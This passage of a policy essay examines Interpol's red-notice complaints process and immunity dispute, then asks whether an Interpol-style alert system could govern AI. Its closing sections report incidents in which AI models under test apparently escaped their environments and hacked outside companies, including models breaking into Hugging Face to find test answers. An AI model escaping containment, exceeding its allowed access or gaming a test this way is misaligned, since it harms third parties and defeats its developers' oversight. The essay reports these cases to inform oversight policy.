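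The CCF is a further safeguard, and it often rules against the government that requested the notice. Two Salvadoran human rights lawyers in Spain faced extradition proceedings, but Interpol revoked their red notices as politically motivated, and Spain later granted both asylum. Amnesty's claim that Interpol has failed to "even challenge" abusive states goes too far, since the leaked memos record repeated objections to Russian requests and extra checks on several countries.

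Interpol's defence of its secrecy is less convincing. A spokesperson told Tatlow that the data rules prevent it from publishing figures by country, and that naming countries under corrective measures could politicise the process and harm cooperation against organised crime. The second point has some merit, because a humiliated government may stop answering requests about real criminals. But the CCF has named the countries behind the most contested notices in several past reports, and Interpol itself announced the measures against Russia. Interpol's members also wrote the data rules and could change them.

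### Reforming the complaints process

The CCF received 120 requests in 2002 and 2,743 in 2023. It has four months to decide whether people may see their data and nine months to decide whether to delete it. *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), a set of proposals from the European Criminal Bar Association, reports that the CCF very often misses these deadlines, as the CCF has acknowledged. The association wants the CCF to have more staff, meet more often and regularly update applicants on their cases.

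At present the CCF questions the country that requested the notice, and may then invite final comments within 30 days, but it does not show the applicant the country's answers. The applicant reads a summary of the country's case only in the decision, when it is too late to reply. The association's most important proposal is that the CCF send the applicant the answers, and any material behind them, before the 30 days begin. It would allow exceptions for sensitive information, but would require a summary where possible. The change would have few drawbacks, because the proposal mainly covers information the country has already agreed to release.

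Outsiders also find it hard to learn from past decisions. Bromund counted 61 published case summaries, fewer than 1% of the cases decided since 2017. Lawyers therefore have little guidance on which arguments succeed, and other governments cannot easily check whether the CCF treats similar cases alike.

In November 2025 the General Assembly changed the CCF's statute, with mixed results. The General Secretariat must now tell the CCF within 45 days whether it holds data on an applicant. In 2024 some replies reportedly took up to six months. But if the Secretariat is conducting its own compliance review, the CCF must wait for the result, which has no firm deadline. Bromund and colleagues, who include lawyers for complainants, worry about people in detention who face imminent extradition. The CCF can order temporary measures at any time, such as blocking the data, but the new rule might prevent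 it from doing so until the Secretariat has finished its review.

A further review of the statute followed in 2026, and INTERPOL's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026), dated 20 July, invited outside proposals. The General Assembly then met in Hong Kong, closing on 3 December. In its announcement, INTERPOL highlighted resolutions on child victims, fugitives and AI-enabled crime rather than the complaints process.

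Money may help more than another change to the rules. Red Notice Monitor reports that Interpol's operating budget rose from €115.7 million in 2025 to €140.9 million in 2026. Interpol could use the increase to pay for many more reviewers.

### The dispute over immunity

The quality of the CCF matters even more because Interpol is seeking wider protection from national courts. In November 2025 its members adopted a general agreement on privileges and immunities by 117 votes to 2, with 26 abstentions, according to INTERPOL's *Resolution No. 1* (2025). Interpol had previously negotiated such protection country by country. Interpol argues in *Privileges and Immunities* that common rules would keep any single government from interfering in its work, protect police information and let staff travel quickly in an emergency. The immunities would not cover private conduct.

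The *General Agreement on the privileges and immunities* (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 2026) protects Interpol from legal proceedings in the countries that join, with a few exceptions such as traffic accidents. It also makes Interpol's archives inviolable. A person who lost a job or spent months in prison because of an improper notice would therefore have little chance of suing Interpol in those countries, unless Interpol waived its immunity. People can take complaints about their data to the CCF.

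Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement*, urge governments not to join the agreement, arguing that it would make it easier for autocratic regimes to persecute people who have fled abroad. International organisations commonly have immunity, and Interpol would find it hard to operate if any member's courts could seize its files. But courts have accepted such immunity partly on the condition that people have a reasonable alternative to suing. A former chair of the CCF warned members in 2016 that Interpol's immunity could face challenges if applicants had no effective remedy. An applicant who cannot answer the other side's case before the decision has a good argument that the remedy is not effective.

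Eleven countries, including Austria, Serbia, Libya and Nicaragua, signed the agreement on 27 November 2025. As of mid-2026, its entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *General Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, listed no ratifications and no date of entry into force.

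## Would an alert system work for AI?

A country can already ask Interpol for a red notice against someone who uses AI to commit a crime, such as cloning a voice to defraud a pensioner of her savings. An AI system alert would concern the software itself. For it to work, recipients would have to receive it in time, recognise the system and have the power to restrict it. Developers would also need protection against false accusations.

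### Police work against AI-enabled crime

In a cyber threat assessment, INTERPOL (2026) linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa, though that could mean anything from a better-written phishing email to a largely automated attack. On 3 December 2026, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism. 陳 (2026) reports in *國際刑警警告人工智能助長罪案與恐怖主義* that it passed by a large majority, and that Interpol's head of cybercrime warned that AI was contributing to telephone and romance scams.

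Legal Daily's *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪* (2026) describes some of the police work behind the resolution. An international operation called Rapidstrike used an AI tool from the Hong Kong police to help block phishing and fake websites. In a counter-terrorism operation, 11 countries used AI to sort more than 100,000 images and linked 126 people to terrorist activity. They also found an extremist group that was recruiting young people online and planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia.

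This is ordinary police cooperation with better software. The targets are people and websites, and existing notices and diffusions suit them well enough.

### What an alert would identify

A red notice describes one person, who can be in only one place, whereas an AI system can run as thousands of copies at once. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, the developer's name is enough to identify the model, and the developer can switch it off. In that case, a phone call to the developer might achieve as much as a worldwide alert.

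An alert would matter more for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, because anyone can download, rename and alter it, and nobody can recall it. Such a model is also harder to describe in an alert. Investigators could search for exact copies of the original file, but a small change would defeat the search.

Border officers can recognise a fugitive partly because governments issue passports. LawAI summarises a 2023 proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a registry of crucial AI systems and a standard database of incidents. A registry would let alerts identify specific models, at least those from large developers. It would help less with altered copies, since people who change a public model to misuse it are unlikely to register their version.

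Orange and purple notices are closer precedents than red ones because they don't have to concern a person. An alert modelled on the purple notice could describe how AI agents behaved during a break-in without naming the model, which investigators may not know at first. The red notice is a useful comparison only when there is a developer to accuse. But a good description of a new attack also helps attackers, and Interpol's members include governments that hack one another. Whoever wrote the alert would have to leave out some details that defenders want.

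Interpol could create a new colour of notice for AI and pilot it first, as it did with the Silver Notice. An AI notice would still be a police instrument, though, and an AI system can be dangerous before anyone has used it to commit a crime.

### Who could act

When a red notice leads to an arrest, it relies almost entirely on laws, powers and agreements that already exist. Murder and fraud are crimes nearly everywhere, police have powers of arrest, and many countries have extradition treaties. Most countries would have no comparable laws, powers or treaties for acting on an alert about an AI system.

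Cybercrime law comes closest to covering AI misuse. Red Notice Monitor's *At 2025 General Assembly, INTERPOL Releases Four Approved Resolutions* describes a resolution that encourages members to ratify the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. The convention requires countries to criminalize intentionally entering a computer system without permission. That covers a person who directs an AI agent to break into a network. It fits poorly when a developer loses control of a model during a test and the model breaks into a network, because anyone involved may not have intended the break-in.

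Regulators with the right powers can act without proving intent. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it if it doesn't comply. The Commission's AI Office has held enforcement powers since August 2026. Its first test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

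Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might receive an alert about a model under test and have no power over it. The procedure is also slow. In early December, five months after the first incident, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

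A treaty could require states to act on an alert. LawAI describes a 2013 proposal by Wilson under which a body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a line of research. If there were, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. That is far more than a red notice requires, and governments that have never agreed on the legal effect of red notices would probably resist it.

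Most countries would use an alert defensively. A government with no major AI developer or large data centre in its country can still tell its hospitals and banks what to look for. Those organisations can check their systems and close accounts without a new law, and national computer emergency teams already exchange warnings of this kind. These teams would make better contact points than Interpol's National Central Bureaus, though even they may be short of expertise. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, says the institutions responsible for safety lack the developers' technical knowledge and their awareness of what is happening inside the models.

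### Whether a warning could come in time

In the LawAI review, Maas and Villalobos raise the possible criticism that international institutions may respond far too slowly once a dangerous system is in use, especially a misaligned system, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. They do not test this criticism against cases. It is most persuasive for a model that can spread or act within hours. But criminals may use the same fraud tool for months, and a warning that arrives in the second week could still protect many people.

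According to the review, two warning systems also deserve more attention as models for AI. One is the World Health Organization's (WHO's) declaration of an international health emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be such an emergency. WHO's Director-General consults an expert committee before declaring one, and can then recommend measures, which governments are free to ignore.

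The declaration can come long after the first report. WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. A month is a long time for software. But the rule separates the government's quick report from WHO's slower judgement, and an AI alert system should do the same. Interpol already does something similar with orange notices.

The other is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments adopted it five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union had admitted only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. If an accident may spread radiation across a border, the country where it happened must immediately tell the states at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where.

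The system for reporting nuclear accidents is probably the best precedent for accidents at AI companies. The country with the most information reports its own accident, so nobody has to prove an accusation first. An AI version would require developers to tell their own government, which would then tell others. It would fail if the developer did not know what its system had done. AI accidents would also be easier to hide, because nuclear fallout can be traced roughly to its source, while the victim of an AI agent may have no idea who was running it.

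Both systems respond after something has gone wrong. IAEA inspectors try to find the danger earlier, by checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. LawAI lists several proposals for doing this with AI. Altman and others want an authority that can inspect systems, require audits and limit deployment. Ho and others suggest self-reporting by developers and inspections of large data centres, and Guest adds monitoring mechanisms on the chips. If these measures worked, they would address the objection about speed better than any alert could.

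The objections to inspection are serious too. Stewart argues that nobody can safeguard AI systems in the way inspectors safeguard nuclear material, and prefers the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess whether a country's own regulation is ready. Drexel and Depp expect governments to find such close oversight prohibitively difficult to negotiate. The IAEA's history supports their view. It was set up in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, but gained its leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and stronger powers of verification only in 1997. Howard worries that central control would entrench the companies that already lead.

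Trager and others propose a compromise in which an international body certifies each country's regulator and leaves most inspection to that regulator. Countries would put up trade barriers against countries whose regulators weren't certified. Companies would have less reason to worry about their secrets leaking, but the plan relies on countries with large markets being willing to shut out a major AI producer.

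An alert system needs much less agreement than inspection, so governments could start one sooner. It would still be useful after inspection began, because inspectors miss things. Chesterman's proposed agency, also in the LawAI review, would do both. It would set safety standards, develop the forensic skills to trace "rogue" AI to those responsible, and notify governments early of emergencies.

### False and political alerts

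A false red notice can get an innocent person jailed, while a false AI alert would mainly drive away a company's customers and investors. That is a lesser harm, and large developers can pay for good lawyers. But the temptation to misuse AI alerts might be greater. A government could use one to delay a foreign competitor's product or to justify keeping it out of the home market. It might also hope that the developer would reveal technical details in its defence. A company could get some of the same benefits by passing damaging information about a rival to a friendly government.

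Interpol's ban on political and military activities would be hard to copy. Governments treat advanced AI as a source of economic and military strength, so almost any alert about a leading model would have political consequences. Excluding military systems would make it easier for rival powers to join, but would leave out some of the most dangerous uses. A government might also suppress a justified alert about its own leading company. Gutierrez's supermajority rule would prevent it from vetoing the alert, though it could still withhold the evidence.

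Gutierrez's arbitration board would have a harder job than the CCF. It would need access to the model, and to tests that neither side wanted to publish, to judge whether a system was dangerous. It would also have to work much faster, because a developer may replace the model long before a nine-month deadline like the CCF's runs out.

The board would have an advantage over Interpol because independent laboratories can often repeat a test on an AI system. The board could require a second laboratory to confirm the result within days, mark the alert as unconfirmed until then, and let it expire if nobody could reproduce the finding. This would work less well if the evidence came from an intelligence service or the test was too dangerous to share. Experts might also agree on the result but disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, attributes the recent incidents mainly to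 engineering failures, according to Reuters.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

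| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | The models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 18–19 | OpenAI employees begin to see signs that the models had escaped |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 28 | OpenAI reports that the models also used accounts on four other services |

The third date comes from Reuters. OpenAI (2026) states that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but gives no date for this.

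An alert could not have stopped the attack, which was over before either company announced anything. The earliest one could plausibly have been issued was 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the intrusion. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a public one without any. A red-notice-style alert would have had no target that day, and a government acting quickly might have named the wrong model. A purple-notice-style alert could have been sent to tell other online services what to look for.

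That warning might have let the four other services check their accounts well before OpenAI published its update on 28 July, although OpenAI has said it contacts affected services directly and has found nothing else as severe. It is less clear who would have sent the alert. Both companies are based in the United States, so the request would most naturally have come from American authorities, but Forlini could not establish when, or whether, Hugging Face told the FBI.

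By 21 July investigators had the models' names, but an alert would have done little to restrict them. One was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had shut off after the incident. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out that month. OpenAI had tested it with weaker safeguards than the public version, so an alert about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have led governments to block a product that differed from the system in the test. OpenAI would have had good grounds to complain to an arbitration board.

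A duty to report accidents would not have helped in the first week either, if OpenAI did not yet know about the escape. An inspection before the test would have had a better chance of helping. An inspector might also have missed the previously unknown weakness that let the models out, but could have asked how quickly the company would notice an escape.

Anthropic and Meta soon revealed that their agents had also hacked companies after mistakenly receiving internet access during tests, the International Bar Association reports. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts. These disclosures came after OpenAI's, which suggests that some companies keep incidents private until another company discloses one. A common duty to report incidents could bring them to light sooner.

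### Calls for an international body

In October 2026, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a body to deal with this kind of accident. Reuters reports that the body would set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant incidents, which would eventually become public. At first, developers would have to isolate advanced models from external networks, under independent oversight.

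The researchers argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. A month earlier, six US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a White House accord on safety measures, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Her confidence seems premature because lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers tests.

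The letter's proposal is closer to nuclear safety than to Interpol, since it combines standards before a test with reports after an accident. A registry is also slower than an alert. It helps researchers and regulators learn from an incident, but a company under attack needs a warning the same day.

Britain has proposed a political agreement that could include the reporting part of an alert system. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based, but most of Interpol's 196 members are outside it and would need another way to receive the warnings.
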